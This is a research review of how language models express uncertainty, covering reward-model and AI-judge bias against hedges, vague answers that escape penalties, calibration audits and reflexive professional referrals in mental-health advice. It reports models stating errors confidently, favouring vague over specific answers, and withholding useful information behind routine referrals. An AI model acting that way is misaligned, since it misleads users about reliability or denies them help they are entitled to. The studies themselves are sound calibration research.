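Zhou and colleagues first measured how often nine models that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic offered in 2023 expressed certainty or doubt. They gave each model 284 multiple-choice exam questions, using 49 different prompts. With a plain prompt, 5% of answers contained any expression of certainty or doubt. When the prompt asked for one, about 65% did. Across the prompts that asked for reasoning or a statement of certainty, 20% of answers contained a phrase such as "I'm certain" and 14% contained a hedge. The answers marked as certain were right 53% of the time and the hedged ones 32%, so the hedges were somewhat informative, but the models seldom hedged unless prompted.

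To find where this reluctance came from, the researchers compared three versions of GPT-3: a base model, one that OpenAI had fine-tuned on example answers, and one that it had also trained on human preferences. The first two used more hedges than expressions of certainty, and the third did the opposite. Llama 2 changed in the same direction between its base and chat versions, although the smallest Llama 2 model still used more hedges than expressions of certainty. These were finished models that may have differed in other ways too, so the comparison suggests that preference training caused the change but doesn't isolate its effect.

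Zhou and colleagues used a reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant to score replies to questions about capital cities, using 30 common openings such as "I think it's". Plain statements averaged 4.03, expressions of certainty 0.82 and hedges −1.86. Reinforcement learning on these scores would make hedges rarer.

The human choices behind these scores were much less lopsided. In four preference datasets, hedges appeared in 5.02% of the texts that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. A text with a hedge therefore had about a 47% chance of being chosen, compared with 48% for a text that expressed certainty, so raters slightly favoured plain statements over both. The comparison doesn't hold content fixed. A writer who hedges may also know less, so raters may have rejected some hedged texts for their content.

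Readers take plain statements as confident. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people only the opening words of an AI agent's answers to hard trivia questions and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. People relied on plain openings nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on "I'm sure it's". When the opening was hedged, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. In the 50-round game described earlier, players gained a point for relying on a right answer and lost one for relying on a wrong answer. In the version where the agent made some confident errors, players relied on 73% of those errors. They also relied on 9% of the hedged answers, compared with 3% in the first test, although every hedged answer in that version was wrong.

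People may mark down hedges as raters yet use them well as readers because players in the game lose a point when they trust a confident error, while raters usually lose nothing when they prefer one.

### Newer reward models

Later work has confirmed the bias in stronger reward models and begun to correct it. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng and colleagues (2024) found that reward models favoured answers with high stated confidence regardless of quality, and that training on human preferences led models to overstate their confidence. They proposed two remedies, both of which reduced calibration error while keeping performance comparable. One includes explicit confidence scores when training the reward model, and the other adjusts each reward against a running average of past rewards.

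In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including OpenAssistant's. Using questions with known answers from four collections, they compared answers phrased as "The answer is" with answers phrased as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". They argued that a reward model should rank these answers as OpenAI's *Model Spec* does, with an unhedged wrong answer last, below a hedged wrong one.

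Four of the five models usually scored a plain wrong answer above a hedged wrong one on all four collections, and the fifth did so on three of them. This in effect rewards overconfidence. Hedging a right answer also made the models worse at picking it over a wrong one, lowering their accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average.

Fein and colleagues then tried to remove the bias. They ran each reward model on many pairs of answers that differed only in the hedge, and averaged its internal activations separately for the hedged and plain versions. They took the difference between the two averages as the direction that represents hedging, and subtracted each activation's component along it before the model computed its score. The table gives simple averages over the four collections, before and after the correction.

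| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer beats plain wrong answer | Hedged right answer beats plain wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 34%, 46% | 40%, 49% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 5%, 60% | 28%, 60% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 13%, 64% | 53%, 74% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 26%, 70% | 52%, 75% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 5%, 60% | 46%, 72% |

Before the correction, three of the five models favoured an unhedged wrong answer over a hedged right one more than half the time. The OpenAssistant model had the smallest bias, but it was also little better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones.

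The correction made the reward models more tolerant of hedges, and the Llama-based Skywork model's tolerance came to depend on whether it could identify the right answer. On one set of exam questions, it had scored a plain right answer above a hedged one in 99.7% of cases when it could identify the right answer and in 98.6% when it could not. After the correction, the figures were 65% and 34%. Average accuracy on a broader test of reward models stayed at 70.1%.

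After the correction, a hedge barely affected whether a right answer scored higher than a wrong one. The corrected reward model could still encourage too much hedging if a hedge now barely lowers a right answer's score. Win rates don't measure how much a hedge lowers the score, and Fein and colleagues did not examine what a chatbot would learn from the new scores.

Truth does raise a reward model's score, but in many comparisons a confident tone raises it more. Fein and colleagues' four newer reward models scored the right solution to a school mathematics problem above a wrong one 75% to 85% of the time when both were of ordinary length. DeVilling (2025) therefore overstates the case in *The Polite Liar* by arguing that preference training rewards the impression of reliability and that "truth carries no gradient" in it.

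All these reward models are public. The large companies' own reward models may be better or worse, and the penalties OpenAI describes may offset such a bias in its training.

### AI judges and "I'm not sure"

Developers also use general-purpose language models to grade answers, both to compare models and to supply training rewards. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested whether hedges change the grades these judges give when the content stays the same. Lee and colleagues had GPT-4o insert common hedges or expressions of certainty into existing answers, and people checked the edited answers.

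In one test, five judges saw a question, a reference answer and a reply, and decided whether the reply was correct. In the other, they chose between a correct and an incorrect reply to an instruction. The table shows how often they recognised a correct reply, first without a hedge and then with one. The first column covers replies written by GPT-4.

| Judge | Reply checked against a reference | Reply paired with a plain wrong one |
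|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95%, 48% | 77%, 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 95%, 92% | 89%, 72% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 83%, 77% | 77%, 58% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 87%, 89% | 93%, 86% |
| GPT-4o | 93%, 74% | 93%, 88% |

The smallest judge rejected about half of the correct replies once they contained a hedge. Larger judges were generally steadier, but GPT-4o, the most capable of the five, rejected about a quarter. Expressions of certainty also lowered most scores, though by much less. As with Zhou and colleagues' reward model, plain statements scored highest.

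Hedging can reverse a comparison between models. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, GPT-4o's answers beat those of the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo 58.6% of the time. When Lee and colleagues added hedges to GPT-4o's answers, they won only 22.8% of the time. A developer who chose models this way would select against hedging, even without intending to.

Hedging barely changed human judges' accuracy. Nine people, three for each wording, checked 100 replies against reference answers, and their accuracy was 87.3% for plain replies and 87.0% for hedged ones, though they agreed with one another somewhat less about the hedged replies. These judges had a narrow question to settle and an answer to check against. Raters in preference datasets choose the better of two texts, often without a reference answer, so tone can influence them more. The result therefore doesn't contradict Zhou and colleagues' finding. It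 suggests that raters would penalize hedges less if developers asked them to check claims first.

The AI judges that Lee and colleagues tested date from 2024 and are several generations old. The larger models gave steadier results, which is some reason to expect less bias now, but GPT-4o's lapse shows that general ability doesn't guarantee it.

### How a vague answer escapes the mark-down

A judge that dislikes "I'm not sure" doesn't necessarily protect readers from evasive answers, because an answer can be vague without hedging. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) defines a vague answer as one that makes many broad claims instead of a few specific ones. In the paper's example, a specific answer explains that exercise reduces visceral fat and so lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes. The vague answer says, truthfully and without any hedge, that exercise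 helps with weight, supports health and enhances well-being.

To measure the preference for vague answers, the researchers collected 100 questions, mostly about research on language technology. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to each question to be broader and shallower, then rewrote that version to be specific at about the same length. Four reward models and three AI judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) compared the two versions. The reward models chose the vague version about 61% of the time and disagreed with the human majority in more than half the cases. The AI judges also favoured vague answers far more than people did.

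Three of the researchers gave the human verdicts, because the questions needed expertise, and these raters knew what the study was about. The layout may also have helped the vague answers. In the paper's example, the vague reply goes through a series of labelled topics, and the same reward models strongly favour structured answers. Rewriting both versions was meant to limit such side effects but may not have removed them.

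The two tastes are compatible because a hedge and a vague claim change different things. A hedge leaves the claim specific and lowers the speaker's commitment to it. A vague answer keeps the commitment and empties the claim. Consider two replies to the borrower with the student loan:

- "I'm not sure, but I think you should repay the loan first."
- "Repaying debt and investing both play an important role in financial health. Interest rates, goals and risk tolerance all shape the right strategy."

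A judge that responds to tone will mark down the first answer because it admits doubt, even though it tells the borrower more. The second sounds assured and covers more topics, and a judge that looks for errors will find none. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague statements may go unpenalized in training data because they are harder to prove false.

If a reward penalizes both confident errors and hedges, a model might learn to say less, as the captioning model did, and so avoid both penalties. A count of words like "probably" would miss that caution. No experiment here combined the two penalties, so this is a prediction, though GPT-4o was among the judges in both studies.

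Bharadwaj and colleagues found that further training can weaken reward models' preference for vague answers. They took pairs of answers that weren't vague, had GPT-4o make the rejected one vague, and trained the models to keep ranking it lower. The models' disagreement with people about vague answers fell by about 23 percentage points, with almost no change in general quality. Developers can therefore penalize vagueness directly if they measure it separately from hedging.

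### Hedging learned from training texts

*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) counted hedges and expressions of certainty in the texts that models learn to imitate and found that their frequency varies by domain. A model may therefore hedge more on one subject than another because human writers did, rather than because its answers are less likely to be right.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model offered only to selected partners in April 2026, describes one such habit. When asked about its own experience, the model often gives answers such as "I genuinely don't know what I am". Anthropic considers some hedging here appropriate, because the model probably can't observe its own workings reliably, but it calls the model's attraction to the topic "excessive, and in some cases overly performative".

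To find the source, Anthropic used influence functions, which estimate how much each training text contributed to a given output. Learning from a text shifts the model's internal parameters in a direction that makes that text likelier. If the same shift also makes the traced sentence likelier, the text has a positive influence on it. In the simplest, first-order form:

change in ln p(sentence) ≈ η × ∇ln p(sentence) · ∇ln p(training text)

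Here p is the probability that the model gives to a text, η is the size of the learning step, and ∇ is the direction to move the parameters to make the text more likely. The product is large and positive when the two directions agree. Repeating the calculation over the training data ranks the texts by how much they made the sentence more likely.

For the model's statements of doubt, the method often retrieved texts about uncertainty over AI consciousness that were written to shape Claude's character. This did not surprise Anthropic, since it uses *Claude's Constitution* in training, which discusses the same doubts. The hedges varied in wording and were traced to varied texts, which suggests that the model was not just repeating a script. But the calculation approximates the effect of a small change in training, so confirming the texts' influence would require training a copy of the model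 without them.

Eleos AI Research, an outside group that studies AI welfare, saw a more fixed pattern in 259 interviews with two earlier versions of the model. The model usually qualified remarks about feelings with "something that functions like", and it always added that it could not verify its reports about its inner states. When interviewers pressed it on whether it was conscious, it usually gave a qualified yes. It also consistently listed hedging less among the changes it wanted.

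Unlike Claude, which expresses uncertainty, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are quoted in a forum post, *Is Claude's genuine uncertainty performative?*, as stating that they do not think they are conscious. The post also quotes Kyle Fish of Anthropic, who said the company aims for Claude's expressed uncertainty to match its own. It considers two explanations for the hedging. Training may have rewarded expressions of doubt or penalized confident claims, or the model may have absorbed Anthropic's reasons for doubt and reached the same view.

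Anthropic's tracing points to the content of training texts, so it supports neither account of what penalties for overconfidence teach. No one can test whether the hedges are calibrated, because there is no verified answer to whether a model has experiences. The case also concerns what the model says about itself, and its hedging on loans or medicines may have different causes. It does show that a company can produce hedging it later judges excessive without any penalty for overconfidence, so heavy hedging in a released model doesn't reveal how its developer scored errors.

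In the card, Anthropic wrote that it wanted to avoid "directly training the model to make assertions of this kind". The habit seems to have lasted for at least a few releases. In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz summarised that later model's welfare findings as including frequent hedging and a reluctance to take positions, similar to other recent models.

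## Tests of released models on questions with known answers

Developers seldom publish how they score errors in training, but anyone can ask a released model factual questions and see which answers it hedges. A model may hedge too seldom, so that it states most of its errors without qualification. It may also hedge in the wrong places, writing "probably" before correct answers while stating its mistakes flatly. A penalty for overconfidence is meant to correct the first problem. If it only made the model hedge more often, the hedges would be as badly placed as before.

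AUROC alone doesn't tell these failures apart. When a grader records only whether an answer contains a hedge, the score reduces to:

AUROC = 0.5 + (share of wrong answers hedged − share of right answers hedged) / 2

A model that never hedges has an AUROC of 0.5, and so does a model that hedges a third of its answers at random. Evaluations should therefore report the hedging rate alongside the AUROC.

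### Hedging that nobody asked for

Sadi and colleagues wanted to measure the hedges an ordinary user sees, and they registered their hypotheses and analysis plan before scoring any reply. They asked 142 questions in two versions, one complete and one with the subject removed. Both versions of a question had the same correct answer, so a gap between them can't come from one set of questions being harder. Five open-weight models replied to each version once, which gave 1,420 replies. In 469 cases a model gave an answer to both versions. It was right only on the complete version in 97 of these cases, and only on the version without the subject in 20.

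Two of the researchers coded the wording as hedged ("I think", "might"), assertive ("definitely") or qualified, which covered everything in between, including plain statements and "likely". The study's unhedged answers therefore include some weak hedges.

The two raters agreed on 92.5% of the right-or-wrong labels that both assigned, but both had marked many replies as wrong when they only asked for the missing information. Before the analysis, the researchers reviewed 468 replies that contained a refusal or a request for clarification, with an AI assistant flagging candidates, and relabelled 247 of them as abstentions. All but nine of the 247 were replies to incomplete questions. Replies such as "I'm not sure which team you're referring to" sound doubtful, so counting them as errors would have made hedges look like a much better warning of wrong answers than they were.

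After the correction, 75.3% of wrong answers were unhedged. The share ranged from 60.8% for Google's Gemma 4 31B to 82.5% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, so a hedge was worth noticing, but the models seldom hedged. The percentages imply about 200 hedged answers out of 1,169, about 128 of them wrong and 72 right.

Those counts allow a rough separation of the two failures, hedging too rarely and placing hedges poorly. If the models had placed all 200 hedges on wrong answers, they would have marked 39% of their 518 errors, and the AUROC would have been 0.69, the highest possible with so few hedges. Poor placement lowered it to 0.56, which removed most of its margin over chance (0.5).

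The models also usually failed to signal when they were guessing. Wrong answers to incomplete questions included a hedge 27.3% of the time, compared with 22.3% for wrong answers to complete questions, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers had told the models to be concise, which may have reduced hedging.

Commercial models did no better in a specialist field. *MRI-Eval* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on MRI physics and the operation of GE scanners. In 5,460 free-text answers from four models, hedging predicted errors no better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.50 for each model. No audit discussed here covers a commercial model from the second half of 2026, so newer releases may behave differently.

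One result suggests the opposite. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) describes a system for questions where a model's memory and a retrieved document may disagree. Each answer includes what the model recalls, introduced by "as far as I know", and the researchers sorted these claims by the wording around them.

| Wording of the claim | Qwen: claims, share right | Llama: claims, share right |
|---|---|---|
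| "I am confident", "certainly" | 626, 80% | 1,025, 71% |
| "I believe", "likely" | 120, 42% | 484, 51% |
| "Not sure", "possibly" | 99, 28% | 237, 30% |
| None of these | 1,758, 59% | 712, 61% |

In both models, accuracy falls as the wording becomes less confident, but Qwen used no confidence wording in two thirds of its answers. Ranking the four groups by accuracy gives an AUROC of about 0.62 for Qwen and 0.63 for Llama. Llama marked far more of its claims but gained almost nothing overall, since 29% of its "confident" claims were wrong. The system also uses a very well calibrated numerical confidence (an ECE of 0.01 to 0.05), and an ordinary chatbot may not have one as good.

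### What an instruction to hedge changes

When Yona and colleagues first measured faithful calibration in 2024, none of their five models expressed any uncertainty until a prompt asked for it. Tao and colleagues repeated the test on models from 2024 and 2025, asking each question plainly, then with an instruction to hedge when unsure, and then with a request for a numerical confidence. The table shows AUROC on SimpleQA, a collection of short questions about obscure facts.

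| Model | Words, not asked to hedge | Words, asked to hedge | Stated number |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

The instruction helped every model, and it helped Claude Sonnet 4 a great deal, also reducing its calibration error from 0.54 to 0.20. So Claude Sonnet 4 had usable information about which of its answers were likely to be wrong, but its wording ordinarily didn't reflect it. GPT-5's numerical confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but its wording hardly did so even with the instruction, and its calibration error stayed at 0.47.

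Because these scores count a refusal as zero confidence, the results in the middle column come partly from models saying "I don't know" rather than "probably". On NQ-Open, an easier set of questions that people typed into Google, the instruction raised the AUROC of three models by 0.05 to 0.09, to between 0.60 and 0.68.

Training can also teach a model to match its hedges to its uncertainty. Tao and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on answers whose hedges matched how much the model's own repeated answers varied. When the model was not told to hedge, its AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.73 on NQ-Open but reached only 0.58 on SimpleQA.

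*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, compared models' wording with the consistency of their own answers instead of with the truth. It tested 16 models on ten datasets, once with a plain prompt and once with each of four prompts that asked for uncertainty. The average cMFG, which measures how well the wording matches the consistency, was between 0.36 and 0.54 with the plain prompt and between 0.50 and 0.62 with the best prompt for each dataset. A model that always sounds certain should score 0.5.

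That improvement is hard to interpret, because a model that hedged every claim at half strength would score 0.75. A more direct check is to compare how sure each model sounded on a collection with how consistent its answers were there. For 14 of the 16 models, the correlation between average decisiveness and average confidence was between −0.22 and 0.23, too close to zero to distinguish from chance. Prompting had made the models hedge more overall, but not more on the collections where their answers were less consistent.

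The two exceptions were the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, with a correlation of 0.65, and Tulu 3 8B, a model from the Allen Institute, with 0.40 at the stage when it had learned only from example answers. Neither had yet been trained on human preferences. After that training, Tulu's correlation was −0.08. This fits the finding of Zhou and colleagues that preference training makes hedges rarer, and it suggests that informative hedges may be among those lost. But the base version of Qwen2.5 7B had a correlation of only 0.14, so most of the evidence comes from one family of models.

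The cMFG figures are rough. Both commercial models in the study scored 0.00 on one collection, but the average for single-claim answers can't fall below 0.25 if all ten confidence bins contain answers, so some bins were probably empty. The figures also depend on how decisiveness is rated. The researchers' revised prompt for the AI judge gave ratings that correlated at 0.67 with people's ratings of the same hedging phrases, compared with 0.21 for the 2024 study's prompt.

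Liu and colleagues then wrote longer prompts that told a model to reflect on its confidence before answering. These prompts raised cMFG by up to 61%, and 83% of the time human judges preferred the resulting answers to those from a prompt that simply asked the model to express uncertainty.

### The confidence behind each phrase

An answer can contain a hedge and still tell the reader little if the model uses "perhaps" and "almost certainly" interchangeably. Liu and Cohan measured what each phrase stands for in a model's own usage. They asked 13 models to answer questions from 11 collections with at most one hedge per sentence, and had another model pick the phrases out. They estimated the model's intrinsic confidence in each sentence from repeated answers, and the value of a phrase is an average:

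value of a phrase = mean intrinsic confidence of the sentences that contain it

If a model writes "I think" in three sentences with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the phrase has a value of 0.8 for that model on that collection. The researchers kept only phrases that occurred at least ten times and treated the absence of a hedge as a separate phrase.

The values were close together. Liu and Cohan report standard deviations of 0.08 to 0.29 times the mean. For a model whose phrases average 0.8, a ratio of 0.2 means that a typical phrase lies about 0.16 from the average. Yet the models' confidence in individual sentences ranged over nearly the whole scale. Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the narrowest spread, 0.08, and were also among the steadiest from one collection to the next. Their steadiness is less impressive because their phrases all mean nearly the same thing, which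 leaves little room for variation.

The values also varied between tasks. A phrase's value on one collection predicted the model's confidence in new answers from that collection with an average error of 0.08 to 0.16. On a different collection, the average error was 0.12 to 0.29. So a reader who had learned what a model's "probably" means on history questions could not assume it means the same on science questions.

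The models were mainly consistent in the difference between hedging and not hedging, rather than in how they ordered their hedging phrases. With unhedged sentences included, the order was fairly stable even if the values changed, and the average rank correlation between collections was 0.68 or more for 11 of the 13 models. When Liu and Cohan removed the unhedged sentences, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3 32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It held up in only one of the five models they show, the small Qwen3 1.7B. A borrower who read "perhaps" in one answer and "probably" in another would learn that both answers were uncertain, but not much about which was more uncertain.

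An earlier study, *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (Liu, Zong and colleagues, 2025), reached the same conclusion by measuring accuracy. It defined the value of a phrase as the accuracy of the answers that contain it. For example, GPT-4o wrote "fairly certain" in 31 answers to one set of yes-or-no questions and was right in 20, so the phrase's value there was 65%. Across seven models and seven collections of questions, a phrase's value differed from the actual accuracy by an average of 8 points on new questions from the same collection and 18 points on other collections. Asking the models for a numerical confidence gave an error of 17 points. The rank correlation of phrases' values between collections averaged 0.21, close to the figures that Liu and Cohan found after excluding unhedged sentences.

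The 2025 study also counted it as a failure that only 4 of its 49 pairs of model and collection contained any phrase with an accuracy below 10%. That standard seems too strict. Six of the seven collections offer a fixed set of answers, usually two to five, and a random guess among five is right 20% of the time. Even a perfectly calibrated model would rarely have had reason to use a phrase that meant its answer had less than a 10% chance of being right.

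The researchers found that phrases drifted less in more accurate models, with a correlation of −0.88 between accuracy and drift, though across only seven models. Liu and Cohan saw the same trend, but the larger models also distinguished less between phrases. A prompt of the *MetaFaith* kind, which makes models sound more faithful on average, also made their hedges more alike. The spread of values narrowed in all four models on which Liu and Cohan tried it, from 0.29 to 0.13 in Llama 3.1 8B, as one would expect if part of the prompt's effect were a general change of tone.

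Liu and Cohan's charts also contain evidence of misplaced hedging. The phrases that accompany a model's most consistent answers showed the widest gap between the model's confidence and how sure the wording sounds to people. Because the model's confidence is already near the top of the scale in these cases, the gap means that the wording sounds less certain than the model is. The researchers suspect that models use these phrases automatically. They chart two models as examples, so how common this is remains uncertain, and a consistent answer may still be wrong.

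### Words for a probability the model already has

A model can hedge badly because it misjudges what it knows or because it misuses the vocabulary of uncertainty. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* tests only the vocabulary, by giving models the uncertainty they must describe. It gave nine models 100 numbers representing a forecasting program's repeated estimates of one risk, such as a flood or a patient's cancer. The model had to choose one of seven terms for how likely the event was and one of seven for how uncertain the forecast was, from "completely certain" to "completely uncertain". The score is the share of pairs of forecasts that the model's terms put in the right order, reduced if it left some terms unused.

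GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 on likelihood and chose the same word every time it saw the same numbers. Its average error against the probabilities that experts attach to such words was 8 points, compared with 24 to 41 for the other models the researchers checked. On uncertainty it scored 0.37, and no model scored above 0.40. A model that used three of the seven words at random would score about 0.3. All nine models kept to a few moderate descriptions, such as "somewhat certain" and "somewhat uncertain". Giving them the two summary figures behind the numbers did not help, which suggests that the problem lies in choosing the words.

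The low uncertainty scores probably exaggerate the failure. The researchers varied uncertainty by changing the number of imaginary observations behind a forecast from 50 to 950. Even with 50 observations, the 100 numbers typically lie within 7 percentage points of their centre. A person shown such a cluster might well call all these forecasts "somewhat certain" and would score badly for it. When the researchers measured uncertainty by the width of the cluster instead, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57. The likelihood result is more reliable. It shows that at least one commercial model can turn a probability into a fitting word when given one, so its trouble expressing uncertainty about its own answers must lie mostly in turning its internal uncertainty into a probability.

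### Doubt as a direction in the model's activations

Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, looked for that private doubt, and for the source of the wording, inside the model. As a model reads a question, each of its layers turns the text into a long list of numbers, its activations. The researchers put factual questions to three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and had a larger model rate how doubtful each answer sounded. They then compared the activations at the end of the questions that drew the most and the least doubtful answers:

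direction = mean activation before doubtful answers − mean activation before confident answers

Adding a multiple of this direction to a model's activations as it wrote made its answers express more doubt, and subtracting it made them more confident. A direction calculated from one collection of questions also worked on two others, so the tone of doubt seems to be adjustable largely independently of the subject.

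For the doubt itself they used semantic entropy. They sampled several answers to a question, grouped those with the same meaning, and calculated

H = −Σ p ln p

where p is the share of answers in each group. The entropy is zero if every answer means the same thing and 0.69 if the answers split evenly between two meanings. The next table shows the correlation between this measure and the doubt that the models expressed.

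| Model | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | PopQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.60 |

The wording follows the uncertainty only loosely in the small models and much more closely in the large one. Part of the looseness is an artefact of refusals. A model that answers "I don't know" every time expresses great doubt, yet its entropy is zero because all its replies mean the same thing. Llama 3.1 8B refused 43% of the questions in PopQA, a collection about little-known people and things, and its correlation there was close to zero. Refusals can't explain everything, since Mistral refused only 15% of the same questions and its correlation was still only 0.15.

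Ji and colleagues then pushed the model's activations in the doubt direction only where the entropy was higher than the expressed doubt, and pushed harder when the gap was larger. In Llama 3.1 8B, wrong answers in a confident tone fell from 32% to 22% of replies. Most of the difference became refusals, which rose from 19% to 28%, and about 3% of replies became wrong answers with a hedge. Right answers fell from 48.5% to 46.4%. On a scale from 0 to 1, expressed doubt rose from 0.49 to 0.61 in wrong answers and from 0.17 to 0.20 in right answers, so the extra caution went mostly to wrong answers. Pushing the activations in a random direction also removed some confident errors, but far fewer. On NQ-Open, confident errors fell from 40% to 35% with a random direction and to 26% with the doubt direction.

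If one direction controls how doubtful a model sounds on every subject, the easiest thing for a model to learn under a penalty may be to sound more doubtful everywhere. Ji and colleagues got a selective result because they measured the uncertainty on each question and adjusted the direction's strength to match. A training reward would have to teach the model to match its tone to its uncertainty on its own. This is a guess about the mechanism, since nobody has yet checked which of these happens inside a model while it trains under a penalty.

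### Hesitation as a style

So far, released models have hedged too little, and when asked to hedge more, they have often put the hedges in the wrong places. The audit that comes closest to finding too much hedging, *Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026), has no answer key. It compared 75 argumentative essays by human experts, 75 by other human writers and 75 by four AI models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All the human essays date from before ChatGPT. The study distinguishes "genuine" markers of uncertainty, such as "might" or "some studies suggest", which tie a claim to evidence or to a degree of possibility, from "performed hesitancy", which sounds uncertain without that support.

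The AI essays contained 0.114 markers of performed hesitancy per sentence, against 0.057 for the experts and 0.058 for the other writers. A typical AI essay had about 12 of these markers and a typical expert essay about 5. The AI essays contained 0.242 genuine markers per sentence, fewer than the experts' 0.283 but more than the other writers' 0.182. They left the question open at the end 24% of the time, compared with 3% for the experts and 8% for the other writers. Bakhshi found no significant differences among the four models, though one of them supplied only 12 essays.

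The prompt may explain why the AI essays contained more performed hesitancy than the human ones, although the more obvious explanation is that models hedge for show. Every AI essay answered a prompt that told the model to take a clear position, acknowledge a counterargument and "engage honestly with uncertainty". The human writers, who were writing mostly for magazines, had no such instructions. Bakhshi thinks the instruction probably suppressed performed hesitancy, so that AI text written without it would contain even more. It could as easily have increased it, because a model told to engage with uncertainty has a reason to display some.

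A language model also did the labelling, and Bakhshi did not test its labels against those of human readers. This is a weakness because telling genuine doubt from performed doubt takes judgement. The performed category includes remarks about how complex a question is, which need not weaken any claim. The labels also depend on wording, so a stock phrase about something the writer really doesn't know can count as performed doubt, while a careful "may" attached to an undisputed fact can count as genuine. Giving human writers the same instructions, or giving the models none, would show how much of the doubled rate comes from the prompt.

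## Advice with no single right answer: medicine, mental health and personal dilemmas

Nobody can mark "you may want to talk to him first" as right or wrong, so the scores that researchers use on factual questions don't work for most advice. Researchers can still study what makes a model more or less cautious. Readers can learn something from a model's caution if it increases when the danger is greater or when important facts are missing, but they learn much less if it is the same in every answer or depends only on who seems to be asking.

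### Referrals in mental health advice

Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Curbside Chatbots*, audited what 41 models recommend for mental health problems. They wrote 19 short cases, ranging from depression and schizophrenia to ordinary grief, and presented each from three perspectives: a clinician describing a patient, a caregiver describing a loved one, and a person describing themselves. Each case ended with one of five questions, such as whether the model would recommend any medication. Every model answered every version three times, producing 35,055 answers, which GPT-5.6 Luna labelled. The researchers did not define correct answers, because experts disagree about many of the treatments.

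The models advised consulting a professional in 95% of their answers to caregivers and patients and in 66% of their answers to clinicians. Part of this gap makes sense, because clinicians are themselves professionals and patients need one to get a prescription drug. The clinician versions also named the diagnosis in all 17 cases that had one, whereas the caregiver versions named it in six and the patient versions in seven. Someone who describes symptoms without a diagnosis needs an assessment, so the audit can't show how much of the gap comes from the missing diagnosis and how much from who is asking.

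The near-uniform referral rate for caregivers and patients looks more like a reflex. Two of the 19 cases, a spouse's death three weeks earlier and a spell of everyday stress, probably called for no treatment. The models mostly recognised this. In open-ended answers, they recommended an average of 1.6 treatments or resources for the stress case and 5.0 for the bereavement, compared with 11.8 across all cases. But about a tenth of the answers to caregivers and patients were about those two cases, and only 5% of all answers to caregivers and patients lacked a referral. Even if every answer without a referral was about one of those two cases, about half of the answers on them must have included one. This inference is rough, because GPT-5.6 Luna found referrals in 85% of a test sample and human coders in only 74%.

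The models differ widely, as a selection shows. Each cell gives the rates for clinicians, caregivers and patients, in that order.

| Model | Advises consulting a professional | States that it is not a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18%, 86%, 86% | 0%, 0%, 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72%, 100%, 100% | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93%, 94%, 94% | 20%, 60%, 62% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 54%, 95%, 93% | 0%, 0%, 1% |
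| Grok 4.6 | 77%, 100%, 100% | 7%, 39%, 40% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro habitually advised users to consult a professional, and did so about as often with clinicians as with patients. Google's later Gemini 3.7 Flash distinguished between the two groups.

A routine referral does little harm unless it replaces useful content. Lisdexamfetamine is the only drug that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved for binge-eating disorder. When asked about medication, the models recommended it in 91% of answers to clinicians and 79% of answers to patients. When asked simply what they would recommend, they named it in 92% and 18%. Flathers and colleagues also had 29 of the models rate treatments for the same cases from −3 to +3. The 20 that never volunteered the drug to the patient still rated it suitable, with an average of +2.2 on the patient's own description and +2.0 on the clinician's version.

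The drug carries significant risks for people with bulimia, anorexia or bipolar disorder, and the models rated it below zero for those conditions. A patient's account of overeating may not rule them out, which is a reason not to mention the drug. But an adviser with that worry could name the drug and the conditions that exclude it, so that the patient could raise both with a doctor.

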